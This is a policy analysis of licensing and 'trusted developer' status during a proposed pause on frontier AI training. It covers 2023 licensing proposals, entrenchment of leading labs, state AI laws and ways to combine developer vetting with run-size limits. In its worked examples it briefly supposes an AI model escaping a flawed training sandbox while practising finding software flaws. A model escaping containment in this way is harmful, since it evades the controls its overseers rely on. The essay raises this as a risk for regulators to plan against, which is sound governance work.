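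Company audits would be even harder across borders. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple to start, but whether these programs succeed depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in a secret government project might face prison for telling a foreign inspector about it. Trusted status relies heavily on this kind of evidence, so rival states would probably find it easier to verify a limit on computation than each other's lists of trusted developers.

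## Whether trusted status entrenches the leading laboratories

Companies that hope to compete with the leading laboratories have their own reason to worry about a list of trusted developers, because they probably wouldn't be on it. People argued over a milder version of this problem in 2023, when several technology companies asked the US government to license advanced AI.

### What supporters of licensing wanted in 2023

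On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a license, Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this, and he agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a license away (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

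Those answers were about models, but Altman wasn't consistent. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes him calling for an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," and an "effort" could be one training run or a whole company.

Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and ran its supercomputers, endorsed the idea a week later. Microsoft's *Governing AI* proposed requiring licenses to train and deploy highly capable models, and separate licenses for the data centers involved. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks and have outside experts test the model. A data-center operator would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards. Microsoft itself would have needed a data-center license, and could then have rented licensed computing power to other developers.

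*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) was more cautious. It proposed requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop one, but only if the risks were severe and other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. A footnote says the government could license either the activity or the entity, and the paper doesn't choose between them. One argument for licensing the entity is that an AI model is hard to define as a regulated product, which Carpenter (2024) lists among the reasons why drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly.

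Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made the proposal closest to trusted-developer status. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), their framework would have made licenses conditional on a developer's programs for managing risk, testing models, governing data and reporting incidents. It would also have let officials audit applicants. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, had no models to sell but supported a similar system in the institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*.

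### What the critics said

In June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied to the licensing proposal in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They took it to mean that only licensed organizations could build the most advanced models, and they doubted that governments could enforce this. Falcon, then one of the best open models, had been trained on only 384 Nvidia chips over 60 days, which they estimated would cost less than $1 million. They argued that as training became cheaper, so many people could afford it that governments would need extraordinary surveillance powers to stop them.

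They also expected licensing to concentrate the market. If thousands of products relied on one company's model, a single security flaw would affect all of them. If every employer used the same model to screen applicants, one person might be rejected everywhere for the same reason. And companies that had won the adoption of a licensing system would have more influence over later policy.

These two objections partly conflict. If anyone can ignore the licensing law, the license holders don't have the market to themselves. But a law can deter an honest startup without deterring a criminal group, because a startup that wants to compete with OpenAI needs investors, customers and many chips, all of which make it easy to find. Licensing could therefore reduce legitimate competition and still fail to stop dangerous training.

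In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objected to regulating model development at all. He argued that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it, so the law should deal with risky uses. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 made this harder to believe, because a rule for public products would not have covered the developer's own testing, even though testing is a kind of use.

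Howard's other main argument has held up better. If the public can use a powerful model only through a restricted service, people inside the company can still study the full model, change its parameters and use it to build the next one. He expected this to make big companies bigger, and thought licensing would add to the effect because newcomers would need permission to match the leaders. A licensing board might also become the most powerful group in the world.

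In October 2023, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organized an open statement whose signatories wanted more open AI models and lower barriers to new companies. They warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power, but did not single out licensing.

Some critics proposed alternatives that would not require officials to choose who may build models. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) favored reports of harmful incidents and outside audits with government oversight, so that the government could learn about risks without a huge new agency. This approach is reasonable if training is legal by default, but under a pause someone still has to decide which training may continue.

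### Could a newcomer qualify?

The critics' worry about newcomers can be turned into a more precise argument against trusted status:

1. Vetting has fixed costs, which a small company must pay as well as a large one.
2. Large companies can afford these costs and can help write the criteria.
3. Only a company that has trained frontier models can have a record of doing so safely.
4. Newcomers therefore cannot qualify.

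There don't seem to be any good estimates of the cost of vetting an AI developer. In customs programs, small firms are much less likely than large ones to have trusted status, which suggests that fixed costs matter. But how much they matter depends on the cost of training. By Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate, a $1 million audit would have at least doubled the cost of Falcon. Howard estimated that joining the leaders in 2023 would have cost about $100 million, so the same audit would have added about 1 percent.

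The cost of vetting is most serious for developers some way below the frontier. The pause bill in Congress would not restrict a training run the size of Falcon's, which took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. A company that can afford a run above the bill's threshold can probably afford an audit.

The wait for a decision may be more expensive. A newcomer has to hire its security and safety staff before it applies, and it has nothing to sell in the meantime. If it spends $10 million a month and the decision takes nine months, it will have spent $90 million before its first large run. An established developer can pay for the wait by selling its existing models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply, but a firm deadline for the regulator's decision might help a startup more.

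Plenty of evidence shows that large companies try to influence the criteria. Microsoft offered to help governments define both the threshold for regulation and the requirements for a license. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to try out safety practices that might later become binding standards, though with academics and civil society involved. Howard pointed out that many of Anderljung's coauthors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

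But this doesn't show that licensing was simply a plan to keep rivals out. IBM's witness at the Senate hearing opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, though she conceded that some tools might need a license. And officials who refused to talk to the leading developers would probably write worse rules, because those companies know the most about how training can go wrong.

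Favoritism is more likely to enter through details that seem sensible. For instance, a rule might require a developer to have 50 people working on security, which fits how large companies operate. A better rule would test whether hired attackers can copy the model's parameters. A company with 40 employees might pass by keeping its model on a few closely guarded machines, while a company with 4,000 might fail because too many of them have access.

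A newcomer's lack of a track record is a serious problem only if the regulator requires one. The requirements that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for a development license include protection against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. A newcomer could have all of these in place before it trained anything. The programs that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would require do not depend on past frontier training either.

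A regulator would lose fairly little by dropping the track-record requirement. Twenty clean training runs are weak evidence about the next one, and a strict rule about past incidents would have excluded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026. A newcomer would have had no incidents to report. Still, officials might favor a company they know over one they don't, regardless of the rules.

Newcomers might qualify for trusted status if the regulator considers more than a company's own training record. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. If the United States had required a company to have its own record of frontier training, Anthropic could not have qualified, but a regulator that looked at its staff and plans might have approved it. Newcomers are still likely to qualify later and at greater relative cost, and during a pause the delay itself could do lasting damage.

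### What holders learn while others wait

Exclusive permission to train during a pause shuts newcomers out and gives the holders knowledge that their rivals are not allowed to seek.

A trusted developer would keep gaining practical knowledge about training large models, such as which data help and how to keep thousands of chips working together. If its methods improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after two years it could build a given model with a ninth of the computation needed by a rival that had learned nothing.

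That probably overestimates the gap, because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and progress might slow if only a few companies could train. Suppose rivals still cut the computation they needed to a third, using what leaked out and what they learned in small experiments. They would then need three times as much computation as the trusted developer. Matching a run that cost the trusted developer $500 million would cost a rival $1.5 billion.

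Even a narrow permission to train can help its holder. A company allowed to train only to correct safety faults still learns how to run reinforcement learning on a large model, and customers may prefer a product whose maker is allowed to repair it. The company would also attract researchers, since few other employers could offer them work on large training runs. These advantages would keep some of their value after the pause ended. Under ordinary licensing, a newcomer could begin training as soon as it got a license, so existing license holders would not gain the same kind of head start.

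This is Howard's feedback loop, except that competitors are also legally barred from advancing. Entrenchment is therefore a much stronger objection to trusted status during a pause than it was to the licenses that companies proposed in 2023.

### A ceiling that applies to everyone

A uniform limit on computation can protect the leaders too. Kapoor and Narayanan saw similar reasoning behind the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

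The effect on competition depends on where the ceiling is. The letter's pause would have let rivals spend six months catching up with GPT-4, since none had yet released a model as strong. The bill now in Congress would bar newcomers from training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, while apparently letting the leaders go on selling the bigger models they had already released.

That lead would shrink if training methods kept improving. The table assumes that the leader's existing model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods improve threefold a year. It compares two policies, a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP for everyone and a trusted status that lets its holder repeat runs of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each figure is the computation needed to train an equally capable model with today's methods.

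| Years into the pause | Leader's existing model | Best new model under the ceiling | Best new model with trusted status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ |

If everyone has the same ceiling, a newcomer nearly matches the leader's old model after three years. If the leader has trusted status and the newcomer remains under the ceiling, the newcomer stays 30 times behind, even if it learns every new method immediately.

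The real difference could be smaller. A company that doesn't have to pay for its next model can earn a good deal from its present one, and could spend the money on people or chips for when the pause ends. It could also use its large model to write training text for smaller ones. A newcomer might similarly train its own model on answers from a rival's public service, a practice called distillation. But in its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asks the government to create channels for reporting unauthorized distillation as an attack. Anthropic has a security reason for this, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but stopping unauthorized distillation would also deprive newcomers of a cheap way to catch up.

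A ban on research into better methods, like the one in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would remove the improvement the table depends on. The leaders' existing advantage would then last about as long as the pause. A legislature that wanted both a research ban and a low ceiling would be accepting that lasting advantage, presumably because it considered the danger worse than the lack of competition.

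On these assumptions, a common ceiling is still better for newcomers than trusted status that only the leaders hold. The leaders keep their existing advantage under a ceiling, but trusted status lets them build a new one every year.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Developers now write more detailed proposals than they did in 2023. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on June 2, 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic also published its framework in June and by October was showing lawmakers a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls this an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

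The law firm infers the bill's likely scope from the June framework. Anthropic's proposal would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with no revenue and a research budget of $300 million would be exempt from the new duties, however large its training run.

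The threshold favors newcomers, because only companies above it would have to test their models, publish reports and submit to outside evaluators. CNA reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill's duties would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so the argument that these duties entrench the leading laboratories has little force.

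The limits on government power are more open to criticism. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* objects that the company would be subject to rules it had written and that the conditions for blocking a model (an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries) are hard to meet.

Anthropic did not invent those numbers, which are almost the same as the ones in a June House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's frontier AI law has a similar clause. But the House draft used the numbers to define the risks that developers must discuss in public documents, and a risk only had to be foreseeable and material. Anthropic's bill uses them to determine when the government may intervene, and the risk must be imminent. A threshold can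 be reasonable for requiring a report but much too high for stopping a dangerous model.

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the laboratories have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The test is about future risk, so a model could meet it without having hurt anyone. But the government would have to convince a judge that an AI disaster larger than any so far was about to happen.

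Judging by press accounts, the bill also seems narrower than Anthropic's own framework. One option in the framework would let an agency stop a developer from deploying more covered models until the developer had published missing reports or replaced an unqualified evaluator. The press accounts mention no such power in the bill. After the sudden government order in June, Anthropic had both good and selfish reasons to want to limit what officials could do.

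Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International. Bullock's view seems fair, because a company can write a useful bill and still resolve doubts in its own favor in the parts that affect it most.

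None of this would give Anthropic an exclusive right to train. But if Congress attached similar protections to trusted status during a pause, that status would be very hard to revoke, while a newcomer would still have to persuade officials to let it start training.

A newcomer may also have little say in how Congress writes the rules. Semafor reported that laboratories and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback on a Senate AI safety bill before its text was public. Advocacy groups can argue for competition, but companies that don't exist yet can't point out which requirements would stop them from forming.

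### Remedies for newcomers

The criteria for trusted status should be published so that applicants can read them before spending money trying to meet them. The unweighted list of factors in the Validated End-User regulations would be a poor model for a status worth billions of dollars. Public comment would give small companies a chance to object to requirements like the 50-person security team. Anthropic's framework would also have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from academics and civil society as well as industry, and hold equally capable models to the same standards.

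Publishing the criteria wouldn't by itself prevent bias, since Congress could write criteria that only four companies can meet. The regulator should therefore have to explain what danger each criterion addresses and accept other evidence that a developer protects against it. If the regulator refused a newcomer, a court could check its reasons against the published criteria.

A newcomer without a record of frontier development could start with provisional status and train under close supervision. Experimental aircraft in the United States are a precedent. Anderljung and colleagues point out that these aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions while their makers test them.

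Officials might allow a new AI developer one training run of 10²⁴ FLOP with inspectors present, then one of 10²⁵, before it applies for full trusted status. If each run and its review together took six months, the developer would qualify after a year. Each stage would also give officials better evidence than they had about the incumbents, which mostly trained their first large models without government inspectors present.

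Granting trusted status to more companies adds risk, because each new holder might lose control of a model or have it stolen. If each holder had a 2 percent chance of a serious theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 8 percent with four holders and 18 percent with ten. More competition among trusted developers also means more of the training that the pause was meant to prevent. A legislature could reasonably decide to admit newcomers slowly, but it should then restrict the incumbents more tightly.

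In 2023, Microsoft supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public facility that would give researchers computing power and data. A facility like this could also help newcomers get through vetting. If the government guarded the building and the network, a small company could train there without paying for its own secure data center.

The facility would have to be large to make much difference at the frontier. A thousand H100 chips at 40 percent of full speed perform about 10²⁴ operations a month. That would be enough for a newcomer's first supervised run, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take eight years. To finish it in three months, the facility would need about 32,000 chips, and other users would have to wait.

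Renting from a licensed private data center would be quicker to arrange. Microsoft expected developers to be able to choose among several licensed operators, or to build their own facilities if they met the standards. But some of the largest operators also develop AI or own shares in companies that do. A newcomer renting from one of them would have to show its plans to a competitor or to a competitor's data center provider. The law could require operators to keep tenants' information from their own AI teams and to charge every developer on the same terms.

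A cap on the number of holders of trusted status would limit the risk of theft but worsen entrenchment, since a newcomer could join only when a holder left. A cap on each holder's training would be more useful. The regulator could give every holder the same yearly allowance of computation, so that the company with the most chips couldn't extend its lead just by using more of them.

An allowance that grew with a company's stock of chips, like the quotas for universal status under the AI Diffusion Rule, would favor the largest companies. A fixed allowance would be better for newcomers, although a very small one might not be enough for repairing large models.

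The law could also prevent holders from selling new products based on the permitted training. They could release a repaired version of an existing model but not a more capable successor. This would reduce the commercial value of trusted status without stopping safety work, though the regulator would have to decide when a repair had become an upgrade.

If trusted status expired after a fixed term, the regulator could replace a holder without first proving misconduct. But fixed terms could also help incumbents, who would have more experience at each renewal. Every developer's status should expire on the same date, so that newcomers and existing holders apply together and face the same test.

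Congress should state from the beginning that no developer is entitled to have its trusted status renewed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that due process requires the government to define clearly when developers gain a legal interest in their models. A company that had spent billions of dollars expecting to keep its trusted status could claim a similar interest in that status.

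A company's staff will still know what they learned after its permission expires. The regulator could require permission holders to share some of that knowledge. Publishing a better way to remove a dangerous behavior would help everyone, including developers who are waiting to train. Publishing a method that made training three times cheaper would help newcomers even more, but it would also help anyone trying to evade the pause, so the regulator would probably have to keep that method secret.

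## Combining developer status with run criteria

AI laws in California, New York and Illinois already use criteria for both the training run and the developer. Their basic rules apply to anyone who trains a large enough model, and developers with high revenue have heavier duties. These criteria determine who has duties, not who may train, but their details are relevant to combining trusted status with run classes during a pause.

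### Coverage triggers in four laws

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A large developer, defined as one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

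As signed by Governor Hochul in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computation for such models, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state has since replaced this test with California's revenue test. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

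The original act also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, if the computation cost over $5 million. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January has no such clause. It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computation threshold but sorts developers by both revenue and spending. The table's figures for the bill come from its July text. The sponsors are rewriting the bill and had not released the new text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

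| Law | Computation | Further test for heavier duties | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year |
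| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Previous 36 months |

Under the House bill, a large developer would need a yearly audit. A very large one would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to keep assessing its precautions, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

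Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The first earned $600 million last year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. The second earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion over three years, mostly its investors' money. Only the first company counts as large in each of the three states, and only the second does under the House bill.

Revenue and spending are reasonable signs of whether a company can afford an audit, but they are very weak evidence of how well it guards its models. A legislature therefore could not create a test for trusted status by copying these thresholds.

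Each extra test joined with "and" also makes a law lighter if the tests are a coverage trigger, because fewer developers have duties, but makes a pause stricter if the tests are conditions for permission, because fewer developers may train.

A rule that requires both the developer and the training run to meet set criteria can leave a gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a powerful AI system be slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if its training cost over $100 million in computation and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach involved an unreleased model, which the bill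 would not cover because it applies only to systems that a company offers to third parties.

### Filing a form and getting permission

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring permission to train. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither text provides for officials to approve the statement, so a developer that completes the form and pays its share of the program's costs can go ahead. New York's bill sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement, as does an earlier Illinois General Assembly text.

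The House bill would let the Commerce secretary suspend otherwise legal work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would not need approval to begin training.

A pause would also need a different way to update its thresholds. Under the July text, officials could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. This makes sense for a law that tries to spare smaller companies as large training runs become common. In a pause, the ceiling would have to fall as training methods improved, so officials would need the power to lower it.

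California's law is more flexible. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both questions matter more during a pause, because a developer that guesses wrong could train a model illegally rather than just file a report late.

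New York's bill also exempts accredited colleges in the state, but only for academic research on AI models, so the exemption depends on both the institution and the activity. In a disclosure law, this saves a university some paperwork, but the same exemption in a pause could let a university train a model of any size and then license it to a company, unless the law also limited what happened to the model afterward.

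### Three licenses for one experiment

Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires approval of the place where animal research happens, the work and the person doing it. A university that wants to test a heart drug on mice, for example, needs an establishment license, which makes it responsible for the animals' housing and care and for having a vet and trained staff.

The research itself needs a project license, which can cover a program of work for up to five years. Before granting one, officials weigh the likely suffering against the likely benefits and check whether the researchers could use fewer animals or none. Each scientist who carries out the procedures also needs a personal license, which requires training and lists the kinds of procedure the holder may perform.

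The experiment is illegal if any of the three is missing. Even a famous university can't start an unapproved experiment, and an excellent project normally can't take place in an unlicensed building.

In a pause, trusted status could serve as the establishment license, and a run class or an individual license could serve as the project license. The main proposals for AI don't seem to include a counterpart to the personal license. A regulator could require personal licenses for engineers who can start large runs or copy a model's parameters, which might help guard against the disloyal employee in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. This might also help newcomers, because a start-up could hire people who were already licensed.

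The project license is a useful model for reducing paperwork because it covers many experiments with a common purpose. Under a similar license, a developer planning 40 safety repairs could describe them all in one application. British officials normally have 40 working days to decide on a complete application, which is tolerable for a five-year program but would be too slow if each repair needed its own license.

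### Committees that approve the use of radioactive material

American rules on radioactive material give well-run institutions more freedom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or a state that has taken over its role, can grant a university or hospital a license of broad scope. Under a Type A license, the most permissive kind, the institution's own radiation safety committee approves individual uses.

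For example, a biologist at the university might want to label DNA with radioactive phosphorus. She applies to the committee, whose members must include the radiation safety officer, a representative of management and people experienced in handling such material. They look at her training, laboratory and safety procedures, then decide. The NRC doesn't review her application first, though its inspectors can read the committee's records later.

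The committee can use its own judgment only within limits the government sets. The license restricts which materials the institution can hold and how much. Unless the license specifically allows it, nobody can release the material outdoors to trace its movement or add it to food, cosmetics or drugs for people. The government also limited Validated End-User status to particular items and sites.

A Type A applicant must already have carried out a reasonable number of activities with radioactive material. Types B and C do not require this, but they allow much smaller quantities. Under Type B, the radiation safety officer approves each use. Type C requires only that the users, or the people directly supervising them, have a relevant degree or equivalent experience and at least 40 hours of training. An institution can therefore start under Type B or C and build the record it needs for Type A,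 much as a new AI developer could under provisional status.

The weak point is supervision inside the institution. The Department of Veterans Affairs has an even broader permission, called a master materials license, under which it issues permits to its own hospitals and inspects them. Doctors at its Philadelphia hospital treated prostate cancer by implanting radioactive seeds. The NRC found that 97 of 116 treatments between 2002 and 2008 had gone wrong, with too little radiation reaching the prostate in some patients and too much reaching nearby organs in others. It fined the department $227,500 in 2010. The errors went on for six years even though the hospital had a safety committee and the department had inspectors.

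A committee of this kind, perhaps including a government examiner, could approve a trusted laboratory's training runs below a fixed ceiling. Most of its members would still work for the company whose product they might delay, as Boeing's certifiers did. The committee would also be harder to check than a hospital's, because an inspector with a radiation detector can find an undeclared source, while an undeclared training run looks much like a declared one.

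### Four ways to combine status and class

Trusted status and run classes can fit together in at least four ways:

- Either is enough. A developer may start a run if it has trusted status or if the run fits a permitted class.
- Both are required. Only a vetted developer may train, and only within a permitted class. British animal research works roughly this way.
- Status speeds review. Every run needs a review, and vetted developers get a quicker one. Nobody can exceed the ceiling on computation, however trusted.
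- Status sets the audit rate. Anyone may start a run that fits the class, and auditors examine fewer of a vetted developer's runs.

To compare them, suppose the pause sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for each run, and the only permitted class is all runs below that ceiling. Two developers have trusted status. A developer that reports a serious incident loses this status immediately and regains it only after the regulator has examined what happened.

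If a developer's status determines how quickly its runs are reviewed, a vetted developer gets an answer in three days. The reviewer checks the run's size and data but accepts the company's account of its security. Other developers wait 60 days for a full review, in which officials also test the security themselves. If status determines the audit rate, auditors examine a tenth of a vetted developer's runs, half of other developers' runs, and every run by a suspended company.

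Five invented applications arrive:

1. A leading laboratory with trusted status wants to train a new general model with 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. The same laboratory plans a reinforcement-learning run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, in which a powerful existing model will practice finding software flaws by running code. The sandbox has a hole that nobody has noticed.
3. A university wants to use 10²³ FLOP to train a model from scratch on labeled medical scans.
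4. A start-up wants to train a general language model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for about 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.
5. The second vetted laboratory reported three weeks ago that someone had stolen a model's parameters. It doesn't yet know how, and it wants to train a better model on the same computers with 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The first application should be refused because the run is ten times over the ceiling. The second should wait until someone repairs the sandbox, and the fifth until the laboratory finds out how the thief got in. The university and the start-up should both get permission. In the table, "yes" means the developer can start the run, and an asterisk marks a wrong decision.

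| Application | Right answer | Status alone | Class alone | Either is enough | Both are required | Status speeds review | Status sets audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory, 10²⁵ run | No | Yes* | No | Yes* | No | No | No |
| 2. Laboratory, small run with tools | No | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| 3. University, medical model | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes, after 60 days | Yes |
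| 4. Start-up, general model | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes, after 60 days | Yes |
| 5. Laboratory after the theft | No | No | Yes* | Yes* | No | No | Yes* |

### How the wrong decisions happen

Two schemes allow the laboratory's 10²⁵-operation run because its developer status covers runs of any size. Even if the laboratory is honest and careful, its vetting took place before the model existed and can't have revealed what a run ten times larger than the law allows will produce. Approving the run is a mistake only if the legal ceiling is set at the right level. Under the pause bill in Congress, whose threshold is 10²⁵ operations, the same run would be a borderline case.

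Officials approve the run with the faulty sandbox under every scheme. The laboratory has trusted status and the run uses only a twentieth of the permitted computation, so it passes both tests. Requiring both doesn't help here because neither covers the sandbox. The three-day review also misses the flaw, because the reviewer accepts the company's account of its security. OpenAI had to deal with a real case of this kind in July.

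The university has not been vetted, so it is denied authorization both when status alone decides and when both tests are required. Its model can only read scans, so the public loses a useful medical tool for no gain in safety. The university could apply for status, but a department that trains one large model every few years would have to build a security program fit for a leading laboratory.

The start-up fails for the same reason, although its case is less clear. A general model of that size could have abilities its developer did not expect, and MIRI's draft would have officials review the run first. Someone who thinks the 10²⁴ ceiling is too high would probably want this application refused. But if the ceiling is right, refusing the start-up while letting a vetted laboratory train the same model does more to shield the laboratory from competition than to protect the public.

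In the fifth application, the run fits the class, and the theft doesn't affect the run's size. If developer status sets the audit rate, the laboratory can start immediately and an auditor will certainly examine the run. But the thief may still have access to the computers and could copy the new model before the auditor finishes. Although an audit can lead to punishment for a false declaration, it can't recover a stolen model.

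The three schemes that stop this run do so only because the suspension was automatic. If officials had to decide on it first, they might be slow. In the American customs program, officials suspended one airline only after two years and 37 further incidents. The laboratory should still be able to apply for an individual license if it needs to train a model to close the security hole the thief used.

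Counting asterisks would be a poor way to choose a scheme, because adding another start-up or another theft to the list would change the totals, and the errors aren't equally serious. Making a university wait a year for its scanner model is less serious than letting a model escape from its sandbox, since an escaped model may do damage in minutes.

### The cost of waiting and of auditing

Using developer status to speed review produces only one error in the table, but the wait could do real harm to newcomers. In AI research, each run often depends on the result of the last. If each run takes ten days, a vetted laboratory with a three-day review before each run can complete 28 runs in a year, while a start-up with a 60-day review can complete five.

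A license for a whole program of work, like the British project license, would narrow this gap. The start-up would wait 60 days once, then have time for about 30 related runs in the rest of the year. Officials would have to describe the program carefully, or a start-up could get approval for one kind of research and drift into another.

Setting the audit rate by status avoids the wait, but it can direct most of the auditors' time to developers with less powerful models. Suppose five vetted laboratories with the most powerful models conduct 200 runs each in a year, and 300 smaller developers conduct four each. Auditors would examine 100 of the laboratories' 1,000 runs and 600 of the smaller developers' 1,200. At 30 hours per audit, they would spend 3,000 hours on the laboratories and 18,000 on the smaller developers.

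The regulator could fix this by basing the audit rate on the model's capability as well as the developer's status. It might audit 40 percent of runs that start from a very capable model, even at a vetted laboratory, and only 5 percent of small runs from scratch. It should also audit a random sample at the same rate for all developers, so that it can compare their records fairly.

### When the developer is dishonest

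Suppose the leading laboratory got its trusted status by lying. It told the regulator that only 30 people could copy its models, when 300 could, and it intends to train whatever it likes.

The damage is greatest where passing either test is enough, because the laboratory's status already covers a run of any size and it doesn't have to lie again. Where both tests are required, it also has to keep its runs below 10²⁴ FLOP or lie about their size. The same is true where status speeds review, though other lies are easier because the reviewer is willing to believe the laboratory's account of its security. Where status sets the audit rate, the laboratory can hide forbidden data in a small run and face only a 10 percent chance of an audit.

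These weaknesses suggest that trusted status should never reduce the checks on the size of a training run, which rely less on the developer's honesty than most other checks do. Trusted status could still reduce the time officials spend reading code or interviewing staff.

Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake in choosing between "either" and "both." Suppose vetting wrongly passes 10 percent of careless developers, and the class wrongly includes 20 percent of dangerous runs. If the two errors are independent, the chance that a careless developer gets permission for a dangerous run is:

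- either is enough: 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28 percent
- both are required: 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent

The results reverse for careful developers with harmless runs. Suppose vetting wrongly rejects 30 percent of careful developers, mostly newcomers, and the permitted class wrongly excludes 10 percent of harmless runs. Then a rule that accepts either test would refuse 3 percent of careful developers with harmless runs, while a rule that requires both would refuse 37 percent.

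The errors are probably not independent. A company that deceives the regulator to win its status will probably also misdescribe its training runs. If every careless developer that fooled the vetters could also fit its dangerous run into the class, the chance of permission under "both" would rise from 2 to 10 percent, while the chance under "either" would fall from 28 to 20 percent. Requiring both tests instead of either one would then only halve the risk, rather than cut it to a fourteenth.

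### When the class is badly drawn

The class in the table is badly defined because it ignores what the model can do during training. The regulator could exclude from the class any run in which the model can execute code or reach a network, unless an inspector has tested the sandbox. If every other rule stays the same, the second application would then fail if the regulator authorizes runs by class alone, requires both tests, or uses status to set the audit rate. It should also fail if the regulator uses status to speed up review, provided the three-day review applies the same condition.

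If either test is enough, a laboratory with trusted status can still get authorization for a run outside the approved class, so improving the definition of the class has no effect on it. This is a serious flaw, because the companies with trusted status are likely to be the ones with the most dangerous models. To fix it, the regulator would have to add the sandbox test to the conditions of trusted status as well, and keep two sets of rules up to date.

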